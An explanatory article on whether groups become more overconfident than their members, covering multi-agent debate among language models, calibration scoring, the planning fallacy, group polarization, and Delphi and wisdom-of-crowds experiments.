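# When deliberating groups of language models become more overconfident than individuals

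## What does it mean for a group to be more overconfident than its members?

In multi-agent debate, several language models (programs that generate text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT) answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. A vote or an average then determines the final answer. Deliberation is any procedure in which members see each other's answers or reasons before giving a final one, and debate is its most familiar form among models. Developers use such groups in the hope that the members will correct each other's mistakes, which works only if the members make different mistakes. When they all tend toward the same mistake, each model reads answers that repeat its own error, and the group may become much more certain without becoming more accurate.

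Whether a group becomes more overconfident than its members is mostly an empirical question, but the answer also depends on how experiments define a group's certainty and what they compare it with. Experiments differ on both, and these choices can reverse the conclusion.

### How models deliberate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) established the procedure that later work followed. Several copies of one model, usually three, first solved a problem separately. The researchers then added the other copies' responses to each copy's prompt and asked for an updated response, usually for two rounds. One problem asks for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy reached 225 by guessing, and another calculated 595. After reading the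 second solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to the correct answer, 595. The copies generally accepted each other's answers rather readily, and prompts that made them slower to do so led to longer debates and better final answers.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) defines the loop formally. In each round, every member receives the question and the others' responses from the previous round, then writes a new response. After the last round, a majority vote picks the group's answer. For forecasts, a mean or median of the members' probabilities can replace the vote. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes ReConcile, a system that weights each vote by the member's stated confidence, rescaled.

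A group is homogeneous if its members are copies of one model and diverse if they are different models. Multi-agent debate differs from two-sided debate, in which two models argue for opposite assigned answers before a judge, because models in a multi-agent debate don't have to take a side.

### Scoring a stated probability

A forecaster is calibrated when about 70% of the statements they give a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster is overconfident when their stated confidence exceeds their accuracy. The simplest measure of overconfidence is average stated confidence minus accuracy.

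Overconfidence is different from optimism, which means overestimating the chance of a favourable outcome. A model that gives a project a 55% chance of finishing on time, when only 30% of such projects do, is optimistic but far from certain. If it gives a project a 95% chance of failing when 80% of such projects fail, it is overconfident and pessimistic.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can be perfect on either calibration or discrimination and still do badly on the other. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. The first assigns 60% confidence to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling which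 answers to trust. The second assigns 95% to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence is 91%, which makes it overconfident by 31 points.

Two scores grade probabilities against outcomes, and lower is better on both:

- Brier score = the mean of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.
- Log loss = the mean of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

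A 90% forecast has a Brier score of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The log loss for the 90% forecast is 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. The two scores differ most near certainty, where log loss penalizes errors much more heavily. For a wrong forecast, going from 99% to 99.9% raises the Brier score only from 0.98 to 0.998, but it raises log loss from 4.6 to 6.9, and log loss has no upper limit.

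The Brier score can also be written as the unavoidable uncertainty of the question set, plus calibration error, minus a term for discrimination. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used this split on 100 prediction-market questions, with Claude Opus 4.6 as every group member. Averaging the forecasts of three members who did not communicate gave a score of 0.159, better than the 0.170 from debate. Calibration error was 0.020 in both, and the gap came from discrimination, which was 0.110 without communication and 0.100 with debate. A group that had to keep talking until its members' probabilities nearly matched, or three rounds had passed, scored 0.181 and did worse on both calibration and discrimination. None of these differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so they are more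 useful for illustrating the split than for ranking the procedures.

### Three readings of a group's confidence

A single model gives one confidence figure, but a group's confidence can be defined in at least three ways: the average of the members' stated confidences, the share of members who agree on the leading answer, or a pooled probability calculated from all the members' figures. Most descriptions of debate systems don't specify which one they mean. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) point out in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* that earlier work used confidence to start debates or settle disagreements without defining a confidence for the final answer.

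Suppose two members answer yes at 90% and a third answers no at 90%. They talk, and the third switches to yes at 80%.

| Reading | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence in own answer | 90% | 87% |
| Share agreeing on the leading answer | 67% | 100% |
| Pooled probability of yes (simple average) | 63% | 87% |

Did the group become more confident? By the first row it became slightly less so, by the other two a great deal more.

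Agreement and stated confidence can also diverge in real groups. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran groups of ten copies of small open models through three rounds. With Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, a set of school arithmetic problems with large numbers, only 42.3% of members agreed on the leading answer after debate, and the group's vote was right 20.7% of the time. The low agreement would have been a warning sign, but members' stated confidence was extremely inflated, as it was in every configuration the study tested. With Qwen2.5-7B, the agreement rate would have been misleading. On a set of hard science and logic questions, agreement was 90.1% after debate, against 81.7% for copies that had revised alone, but accuracy was six points lower.

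Deliberation can raise or lower stated confidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that it rises during deliberation, and more in wrong cases than in right ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that it fell by 3 to 5 points after debate in panels of AI judges.

### More overconfident than whom?

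The most natural comparison is with the average member before discussion, but it makes debate look better than it is. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open models on four automatically scored tasks. A single model averaged 80.4% and a debate among three copies averaged 84.4%, but the debate produced nine answers per question, compared with one for the single model.

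Independent pooling removes that advantage. It combines answers that members gave without contact, by averaging, median or vote. When Ferreira and colleagues took a majority vote over nine separate answers from each model, accuracy was 84.8%, using less than a third of debate's total tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for). *Debate or Vote* (2025) likewise attributes most of debate's apparent gains to voting. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting without discussion raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%. In contrast, Du and colleagues found that debate reached 81.8% on arithmetic and a majority vote 69.0%, though they used a 2023 model and their factual tests had no voting baseline. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews comparisons at equal cost, most of which found no advantage for debate. One workshop study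 put debate 1.3 points ahead, a margin within that study's stated uncertainty.

Debate also gives each member a second look at the question, which may help even without seeing other members' answers. Isolated revision controls for this by having a model reconsider its own answer without seeing any others. Bertalanič and Fortuna's results for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard show why this control matters. The model scored 25.6% in a single pass and 58.8% after debate, but 61.0% after isolated revision. Copies that read solutions to unrelated problems scored 63.2%.

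A harder test is to compare the group with its best member. Elahi and colleagues compared two-model debates with whichever member of the pair had done better on separate validation questions. Debate scored 3 to 8 points lower on four of five datasets and about 4 points higher on the fifth, a set of college exam questions. Some studies count a question as solvable if any member had the right answer. This "oracle accuracy" is more an upper limit than a baseline. If ten members guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, but nobody could tell which one.

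The choice of baseline affects comparisons of overconfidence as well as accuracy. Suppose the average member states 80% confidence before discussion and is right 60% of the time, which makes it overconfident by 20 points. After discussion, the group states 90% confidence and is right 75% of the time, a gap of 15 points. Pooling the first answers without discussion would have given 80% confidence and 76% accuracy, a gap of 4 points. The group therefore counts as less overconfident than its average member, but nearly four times as overconfident as independent pooling. Independent pooling and isolated revision are better baselines for testing whether discussion itself increased overconfidence, because the average member had neither several answers to draw on nor a chance to reconsider.

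### When is a group entitled to be surer?

Suppose three members consider a yes-or-no question. Each starts at 50%, before seeing any evidence, and ends up at 70% for yes. How sure should someone who hears all three be?

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a rule that multiplies the members' odds. If three members each report 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The rule assumes that the members' reports are independent given the true answer. For example, once we know the answer is yes, learning one member's figure tells us nothing more about another's. Three people who each ran their own test might meet that condition. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) gives an intuitive account of why multiplying is right for them, which is that it in effect adds the other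 person's evidence to one's own.

Now suppose all three read the same report and drew the same conclusion from it. The right figure is still 70%, and a group that announces 93% has counted one report three times. Easwaran and colleagues describe three friends in Southern California who each put the chance of a sunny Saturday at 80%, only because it is sunny there 80% of the time. Multiplying their odds would give more than 98%, even though none of them has any information about that Saturday's weather.

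So a group that becomes more confident is not necessarily making an error. If its members have independent evidence, a group that stays at 70% is underconfident by 23 points. Simple averaging has this defect because an average can never exceed the most confident member's forecast. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives this as one reason to push averaged forecasts toward 0 or 1, and the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident pool. If the individual forecasters are overconfident, the same effect can help by offsetting their overconfidence.

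Most real groups fall somewhere in between because their members' evidence partly overlaps. Satopää and colleagues (2014) model this case. Elahi and colleagues estimated the overlap for pairs of debating models by fitting a discount on the multiplied odds, where 1 would mean fully independent evidence. The best-fitting value was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. Applying that median to a group of three would lower the 93% to about 84%, though this is only an illustration because their groups had two members.

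Repeated rounds make it harder to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Once the three members have each moved to 93%, those figures already reflect everyone's evidence. If each member treats them as fresh reports and multiplies again, the group reaches 99.95% without any new evidence. Easwaran and colleagues work through a smaller example, in which a person at 80% consults two peers who have already conferred. The person ends at 95% but should have ended at 90%.

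A shared leaning needs its own correction. If all three members are known to say 60% when they have no evidence either way, a report of 70% is weaker support than it looks, and the multiplied figure drops from 93% to 79%. Adding more members with the same leaning does not reveal it. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) separates bias from noise for this reason. Suppose ten members estimate how long a job will take, and the truth is 30 days. Each member's estimate is 10 days too low on average, with independent random scatter of about 6 days. Averaging the estimates shrinks the scatter to 6/√10, or about 2 days, but leaves the 10-day bias unchanged. One member might report 20 days, give or take 6, while the group would report 20 days, give or take 2. The group would therefore be far more overconfident than any of its members, even before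 any discussion.

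## Does open discussion make human groups more optimistic and more certain?

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, a bias psychologists call the planning fallacy. It is a good test of whether groups can correct a bias their members share, because researchers can compare each prediction with the actual finishing time. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found the error in both academic and everyday tasks. In one study, students finishing a thesis predicted they would need about 34 days on average, but they took about 56. People underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. When predicting their own times, they thought about how their plan would unfold and gave little weight to how long similar work had taken them before.

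The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a whole team making this error in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he was working with teachers and students on a school textbook about judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how much longer the draft would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Fox rated this team slightly below average, yet his own estimate had been in line with everyone else's. The team carried on anyway, and the book took another eight years.

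Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky used "inside view" for a forecast built from the details of the case and "outside view" for one that starts from the record of similar cases. Kahneman admits that the accuracy of Fox's figures was a fluke, but they were at least roughly right, unlike the written estimates.

The team members made their estimates privately, and averaging them would have given about two years, so discussion didn't cause this error. Fox recalled the evidence the team needed only when someone asked the right question. An open discussion might have prompted that question, or it might have stayed on the chapter outline.

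### Groups that predict their own work

In three studies, Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005), in *Collaborative planning and prediction*, compared predictions people made individually with predictions groups reached through discussion. Participants predicted when they would complete group projects, some of them brief laboratory tasks and others extensive real-world projects, and the researchers recorded the actual times. Group predictions were too early in all three studies, and individual predictions were too early in the first two. Group predictions were also more optimistic than individual ones.

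*The planning fallacy and group predictions* (Messervey, 2002), a master's thesis that Buehler supervised, describes three experiments in which people facing a joint task either discussed it or thought about it in silence before predicting how long it would take. At least two of the experiments probably reappear in the 2005 paper, so the thesis is more useful for its detail than as separate confirmation.

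- Study 1 used a puzzle that participants solved together in a laboratory. They overestimated how long it would take, possibly because they had no experience with the task.
- Study 2 also used a puzzle, but Messervey told participants how long earlier groups had taken and offered money for finishing quickly. They underestimated the time, and discussion made their predictions more optimistic.
- Study 3 used a take-home assignment, again with an incentive. The results went the same way as in Study 2.

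Half the participants in Studies 2 and 3 also made a private prediction first. For those who then thought in silence, the process was close to isolated revision, so a second look at the question can't easily explain the effect of discussion. In Study 2, participants predicted too early even though they already had an outside view from earlier groups' times.

Study 1 illustrates that being more optimistic than individuals is different from being too optimistic. If a group expects a puzzle to take 20 minutes, the puzzle actually takes 12, and discussion lowers the prediction to 15, the group has become both more optimistic and more accurate. Added optimism makes predictions less accurate only if people already expected to finish too early, or if discussion pushes their prediction below the actual time.

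Buehler and his co-authors found that discussion increased people's focus on factors that would help them finish, which the researchers call "planning for success", and that this focus statistically accounted for the greater optimism. An experiment that changed people's focus directly would be stronger evidence. *The Hourglass Is Half Full or Half Empty* (2005) comes a little closer to such an experiment. Groups predicted when they would complete a course project, and some thought of the time left as little while others thought of it as lots, although the actual time was the same. The groups with "little time" showed less of the planning fallacy and had fewer thoughts about success.

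The effect of discussion isn't always easy to reproduce. In *Rational enough to know better, confident enough to ignore anyway*, Gharbi (2018) had participants predict how long they would take and how well they would perform on two group exercises, first individually and then together. The shift toward optimism after discussion narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Software teams that became less optimistic

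An experiment with professionals found the opposite. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) describes it in *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects*. He and Magne Jørgensen recruited twenty employees of a Norwegian web-development company. Each spent 45 to 60 minutes estimating the hours needed for a real project, an online version of a technical encyclopaedia. They then formed five groups of four, each with an engagement manager (responsible for sales and clients), a project manager, a user analyst and a programmer. The groups had about an hour to agree on an estimate. The project actually took 2,365 hours.

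| Group | Range of first estimates (hours) | Average first estimate | Estimate after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 960–1,500 | 1,155 | 1,100 |
| B | 585–1,820 | 1,274 | 1,500 |
| C | 220–1,850 | 908 | 1,550 |
| D | 547–914 | 685 | 1,339 |
| E | 900–2,286 | 1,418 | 2,251 |

Four of the five groups gave a higher estimate than their members' average. Across all five, the average estimate rose from 1,088 hours for individuals to 1,548 for groups, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.024). The groups were still too optimistic, but their estimates averaged 35% below the actual hours, compared with 54% for individuals.

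Group D is the most informative case because its members' first estimates were all below 1,000 hours, yet they agreed on 1,339. Averaging those estimates, voting on them or deferring to the most cautious member would have given a number below 1,000. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen report that groups sometimes identified necessary activities that no individual had listed, and five participants wrote that their own estimates had been lower than the group's mainly because they had forgotten activities.

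The participants seem to have believed the new figures. Their private estimates after the discussion averaged 1,424 hours. Eleven of the twenty had started below 1,000 hours, and only one was still below that at the end, a programmer who stuck to 220.

This evidence is limited to one project at one company, and another team could have taken more or fewer hours to build the same specification. Nobody re-estimated alone, so some of the improvement may have come from estimating a second time rather than from discussion. Some groups may also have deferred to the engagement manager. In groups A, B and E, the agreed figure was closer to the manager's first estimate than to anyone else's. The videotapes showed open discussion and no obvious peer pressure, but a respected colleague's high estimate could have raised the group's figure, just as a newly discovered task could.

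Later studies looked at planning poker, a technique in which developers discuss a task, choose estimates privately and reveal them at the same moment. Those with the highest and lowest estimates explain them, and the team looks for a consensus. Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006), in *Know when to hold ‘em, know when to fold ‘em*, describe a Norwegian team of four to six people who used it for half their tasks over four two-week work periods. The consensus estimates were less optimistic and more accurate than the average of the private estimates. Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen (2007), in *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker*, add that experts working alone were about equally accurate on a comparison set of tasks. In both sets, the estimate for the typical task was exactly right, so this team had little shared optimism for discussion to amplify.

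Even the actual hours are an imperfect standard for judging the estimates, because discussing the work may have changed how the team did it. Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold found signs that developers spent extra effort simplifying the code on the planning-poker tasks, which might explain why some of those tasks took longer than estimated.

### Why did the results differ?

One difference is whose work people were estimating. Participants in the Norwegian experiment knew that the company hadn't chosen a crew for the project, whereas Buehler, Messervey and Griffin's participants were predicting their own work. The 1994 experiments found that people underestimate only their own completion times, which would help explain why discussion didn't make the Norwegian groups more optimistic. But the planning-poker team was estimating its own work and also became less optimistic, so this can't be the whole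 explanation.

Expertise also matters. *On using planning poker for estimating user stories* (Mahnič and Hovelja, 2012) compared how student teams and a group of experts estimated the effort for user stories (short descriptions of what a program should do). The study analysed estimates from ten of the thirteen student teams that built a web-based records system. The students' individual estimates were too optimistic, and planning poker made them more so. The experts' planning-poker estimates were much closer to the actual effort and tended to be more accurate than the average of their individual estimates. However, the students were estimating work they had to do themselves, and the experts apparently weren't, so expertise may not account for the whole gap.

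Most of the results fit the explanation that the groups differed in what their members could tell each other. When a colleague points out a forgotten task, the estimate can only go up. A programmer can tell the others that the website needs a payment system, and can learn from them that clients ask for changes. Students planning a shared assignment, however, may all know much the same about the work, and they mostly add detail about how they will get it done.

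In the Norwegian experiment, programmers' first estimates averaged 665 hours and engagement managers' averaged 1,487, which suggests that the job roles brought different knowledge. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen thought that experts with similar backgrounds might have improved less. None of these studies varied roles, expertise and ownership separately, so the relative importance of each is still uncertain.

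### Group polarization

The software researchers knew that their result went against a large body of psychology research on group polarization, in which discussion moves a group further toward the side it already favoured. This research began with a 1961 master's thesis by James Stoner at MIT, who used written dilemmas about risky choices. In one, an engineer with a secure job considers joining a new company that pays better but might fail. Stoner asked business students for the lowest odds of success at which they would advise the engineer to move. They answered alone and then had to agree on an answer in groups. The groups generally accepted lower odds than their members had on average.

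Researchers called this the risky shift and at first tried to explain why groups would like risk. One idea was that people feel less responsible for a decision they share. That couldn't explain why groups reliably became more cautious on some dilemmas, such as whether a couple with serious disagreements should marry. Discussion tended to push members further in the direction they already leaned on a particular dilemma, whether toward risk or caution.

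Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in 1969 that the pattern wasn't limited to risk. They had French secondary-school students discuss their attitudes to President de Gaulle and to Americans. The students began somewhat favourable to de Gaulle and somewhat unfavourable to Americans, and both attitudes were stronger after discussion.

It's harder to say what polarization predicts for time estimates. A student who dislikes a policy knows which side they are on, but a developer who estimates 900 hours doesn't think of that as taking the optimistic side. The members of Group D all erred in the same direction, but they moved toward the truth. So a bias that only an outsider can see doesn't have to determine which way a group shifts. The direction depends on why discussion changes people's minds.

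#### Persuasive arguments

The first of the two main explanations is that people change their minds because they hear new arguments. In the version that Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein developed in the 1970s, it works like this:

1. There is a pool of possible arguments about a question, and most of them may favour one side.
2. Each member knows only some of these arguments, and their initial opinion reflects the ones they know.
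3. During discussion, members hear arguments they hadn't thought of, and most of these favour the side that dominates the pool.
4. Members therefore move further toward that side.

The shift should be largest when each argument is known to some members but not to others. If everyone already knows all the arguments, members hear nothing new and have no reason to change their views.

A group can rationally shift toward the extreme when its members have independent evidence. For example, two people are deciding whether a claim is true, and both start at even odds. Each knows two independent arguments for it and one against, and each argument changes the odds by a factor of two. Alone, each person reaches odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If their arguments are all different and they share them all, they have four for and two against, so both should move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

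If they share only the arguments in favour, each member knows four arguments for the claim but only their own one against, so each ends up at 8 to 1, or 89%. The error comes from the one-sided selection, since every argument they exchanged was new and sound. Discussion that focuses on planning for success would produce the same kind of error, because members talk about what will go right and keep their doubts to themselves.

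The same account can explain the software groups. Members mostly told each other about work missing from their estimates, and those arguments favored higher estimates even though everyone had started too low. But discussion can't be relied on to correct low estimates this way. Collins's *Group deliberation* summarizes research showing that information all members already share has a disproportionate effect on groups, even though it should change their minds least.

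#### Social comparison

The other explanation is about how people want to look. Suppose members of a group admire boldness:

1. Each member chooses a position that seems a little bolder than average, based on a guess about what the others think.
2. During discussion, they find out that the others are bolder than they had guessed.
3. Those who now look timid move toward the admired side to catch up or get ahead.
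4. The group's average moves with them.

People can shift toward risk without hearing a new argument. In 1967, Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt let members of some groups see each other's chosen odds without discussing them. These groups shifted toward risk, but less than groups that had a full discussion. Other people's opinions can be evidence, such as when they rest on independent observations. But someone who changes their answer to look bold isn't weighing that evidence, so the shift gives no extra reason to trust the answer.

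Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments concluded that both processes contribute to polarization and that persuasive arguments generally have the larger effect. Most of the shift could therefore be a response to reasons, which would be fairly good news for groups, but the research on confidence makes this harder to accept.

### Does interaction itself make people surer?

*Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995) reports three studies in which people talked to others and then made their final decision alone. This design lets researchers measure each person's confidence without defining a single figure for the group. When people predicted sports results, interaction made them more confident but no more accurate. It also didn't improve their calibration or how well their confidence distinguished right predictions from wrong ones.

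Heath and Gonzalez also tested whether people respond to what they hear in discussion. If discussion works by giving people information, someone who hears the case against their choice should change it or at least become less sure. On the traditional risk dilemmas, people did little of either, and often did neither even when all their partners disagreed with them.

Heath and Gonzalez propose instead that interaction forces people to justify their choices, and that building a justification makes a choice feel better supported. In their third study, people working alone built a case for their position, and their confidence rose. Heath and Gonzalez call the test preliminary, but it suggests that part of the confidence people gain from discussion comes from making their own case.

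These results are hard to reconcile with the view that persuasive arguments fully explain polarization. They don't necessarily rule it out, since people could still learn from new arguments on their own side while ignoring those against it. But then the new arguments would have the same effect as the lopsided exchange described above, and the group would become more certain than its evidence justifies.

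Groups do better when they estimate quantities. Janet Sniezek and Rebecca Henry (1989) asked people, individually and in groups of three, to estimate how often each of 15 causes of death occurs in the United States and to give 99% confidence intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true figure 99 times out of 100. The groups gave more accurate estimates and narrower ranges than individuals did. Collins reports that the groups' ranges missed the true figure too often, to about the same degree as individuals' ranges. If discussion halves both a group's typical error and the width of its ranges, the group becomes more certain but no more overconfident.

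The participants badly overestimated how their groups compared with others, though. According to Collins, 98% of them believed their group's judgments were more accurate than those of most other groups.

Other work also suggests that some of a group's extra confidence is justified by greater accuracy. A reference article from Salem Press describes Sniezek's consensus groups as typically far more accurate than comparable individuals and only somewhat more confident. One factor linked to the improvement was that some groups tended to reach judgments quite different from those of their members, as Group D did with its figure of 1,339 hours. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) found that discussion produced more accurate estimates and greater agreement than independent work.

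People may learn less from each other when predicting sports than when estimating death rates. Two fans who follow the same league probably know much the same facts about a game, and they can't find out who will win by talking. When people estimate death rates, one person may overestimate deaths from accidents while another underestimates them, and the group can cancel out these errors.

Confidence gained through discussion can also do harm later by leading people to give new evidence too little weight. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes experiments by Julia Minson in which people made estimates alone or in pairs and could then revise them after seeing other people's estimates. The pairs were more accurate at first but lost this advantage after the revisions. They would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded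 more to the outside estimates.

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) explains how the same kind of discussion can help on one question and hurt on another. It argues that people's confidence in an answer rises with how many others would give it, whether or not it is correct. On most questions the popular answer is right, so confidence is a useful guide. But when asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, people who wrongly choose Sydney may be more confident than those who choose Canberra.

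Koriat paired people who had answered separately and, without letting them talk, took the more confident person's answer to each question. These artificial pairs did better than their better member on questions most people get right, but worse than their worse member on questions most people get wrong.

Koriat (2015) then let real pairs discuss their answers to a perceptual task and to general-knowledge questions. Simply picking the more confident answer again magnified whatever tendency the individuals had. Discussion magnified it further, possibly because the partners exchanged arguments. The results were very similar on both tasks.

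## Do the Delphi method and forecasting teams avoid the problem?

If open discussion can magnify a group's errors, one remedy is to let members learn from each other without talking freely. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed a way to do this in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), they describe giving experts a series of questionnaires, with controlled feedback about the group's opinions between rounds.

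A typical Delphi exercise has four steps:

1. Each member answers the question privately.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, usually the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers.
3. Members privately revise their answers. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes, anyone outside the middle range has to defend their answer or reconsider it.
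4. After one or more further rounds, the facilitator calculates the group's answer, usually as a median.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explains which problem with meetings each feature should reduce. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, since how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback cuts out talk that serves personal or group interests rather than helping to solve the problem. Calculating the group's answer makes every member's opinion count and reduces the pressure to agree, because nobody has to give way for the group to have an answer.

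Anonymity makes it harder to gain status by looking bold, but members can still see the group's middle position. Delphi therefore removes some, but not all, reasons for following the majority.

### What Dalkey's experiments found

Dalkey's team mostly tested Delphi on UCLA students. They asked for numbers the students wouldn't know but could estimate, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After one round of feedback, the group's median answer improved on 89 questions, worsened on 51 and stayed the same on 80. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time, but the improvements were generally small.

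The comparisons with face-to-face discussion were less conclusive. In one experiment, two groups of five answered some questions by questionnaire and others by discussion. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 of 20 questions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In another, feedback improved the median answer of 23 people on eight questions and worsened it on four. Discussing the questions in small groups afterward improved nine answers and worsened eight.

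Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate than the other groups on 13 indices and less accurate on two. The students then met to discuss some of the forecasts, which made seven of nine from the Delphi groups worse but improved six of nine from the other groups. These numbers are small, but they suggest discussion may be less useful to a group whose members have already exchanged estimates.

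A group's median can improve even when members learn only what other people guessed. If everyone moved to the median, it wouldn't change. But Dalkey found that people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. When the less accurate members moved toward the group, they pulled its mean toward the truth. This explained part of the improvement, and something beyond convergence had to account for the rest.

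The same process can make a group less accurate when the member who disagrees is right. Suppose the true answer is 200, four members estimate 90, 95, 105 and 110, and a fifth estimates 200. The mean is 120. If the fifth member moves halfway to the mean, to 160, the estimates are closer together, but the new mean is 112, which is further from the true answer.

Dalkey found that how much people revised their answers depended much more on how far they were from the median than on how far they were from the truth. He concluded that the groups had converged too much, because their accuracy hadn't improved in proportion to the drop in the spread of their answers. For example, if the spread falls by half but the group's error falls by only a tenth, the spread becomes a worse guide to how wrong the group might be.

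Even the spread of the first answers was too narrow. In two experiments, participants gave both a best guess and a range for each quantity. Dalkey's team combined the ranges into one distribution for the group, which was on average three times as wide as the spread of best guesses and roughly wide enough to account for the groups' errors.

Dalkey found that groups given written reasons from members who disagreed with the majority improved no more than groups without them. Reasons might help more than numbers by revealing a forgotten fact, but the students in this study were answering almanac questions from general knowledge, so they may have had few useful facts to pass on.

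### Is the agreement just conformity?

Reviewers have disagreed about how well Delphi works. Sackman called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Fred Woudenberg's 1991 review, *An Evaluation of Delphi*, found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other judgment methods. Woudenberg attributed its consensus mainly to pressure to conform, conveyed to members through the statistical summary.

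Gene Rowe and George Wright reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi did better than pooling members' separate answers in twelve studies, did worse in two, and tied in two. It did better than ordinary interacting groups in five studies, did worse in one, and tied in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

These counts favour Delphi but don't show how large its advantage is. Rowe and Wright also point out that laboratory versions differ from the original design in important ways, including the members' expertise and the feedback they get. They suggest that a Delphi run as originally intended might do better.

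Greater average accuracy is also compatible with Woudenberg's explanation. People who move toward the median just to fit in will still improve if the median is better than their first answer. But if all the members share a bias, they will converge on a wrong answer. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, warn that the apparent consensus may then make people more confident in that answer.

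### What happens to confidence

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested something close to a simplified Delphi and also measured confidence. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six questions about Swiss geography, population and crime. Participants sat in separate cubicles, gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accurate ones. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's individual estimates on two others, and nothing on the remaining two. The last condition showed how people revised their estimates without feedback, a control that Dalkey's comparisons between rounds often lacked.

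The groups began with a shared bias. On all six questions, the typical first answer was too low, by between 12% and 55% measured by the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few enormous guesses than an ordinary average. Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread of answers but didn't significantly reduce the group's error. It also made participants more confident than those who had revised alone.

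The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's estimates. Lorenz and colleagues scored its position from 6, when it lay between the two middle estimates, to 0, when it lay outside the range. Scores were about one point lower when participants had seen other people's answers. Nobody had argued with them or pressured them, and they earned nothing for agreeing.

Simon Farrell replied that individuals had in fact become more accurate, so they might have had good reason to be more confident. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accept that individuals improved but argue that the group didn't. Both can be true because of an identity:

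average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the estimates

Suppose the average individual error is 100, made up of a group error of 40 and a spread of 60, all measured as squared distances. If feedback reduces the spread to 20 and leaves the group error at 40, the average individual error falls to 60. Members' estimates are now better on average, but the group's combined estimate is as wrong as before.

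Farrell's objection therefore weakens the claim that the members became overconfident. The experiment measured certainty on a six-point scale, which can't show whether their confidence rose more than their gain in accuracy justified. The case for overconfidence is stronger for someone who relies on the group's average. They might trust the average more because the members agreed more closely and were more confident, even though it hadn't improved.

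*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* found that people followed other members' estimates substantially more when they saw the average than when they saw a full list. Dalkey had already suggested telling members only where their answer ranked in the group, to give them a reason to reconsider without a median to aim for.

### When influence helps

Other experiments showed that exchanging estimates can make a group's average more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and a colleague found that this happened reliably in decentralized networks, where no member is more connected than the rest. As in Dalkey's experiments, more accurate people revised their estimates less, and so had more influence on the result.

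*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) proposes an explanation for the conflicting results. In open discussion, a talkative or persuasive person can have far more influence than everyone else. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, that person is in effect a random member of the group. Discussion should then tend to help when more than half the members' estimates are on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and hurt when fewer than half are.

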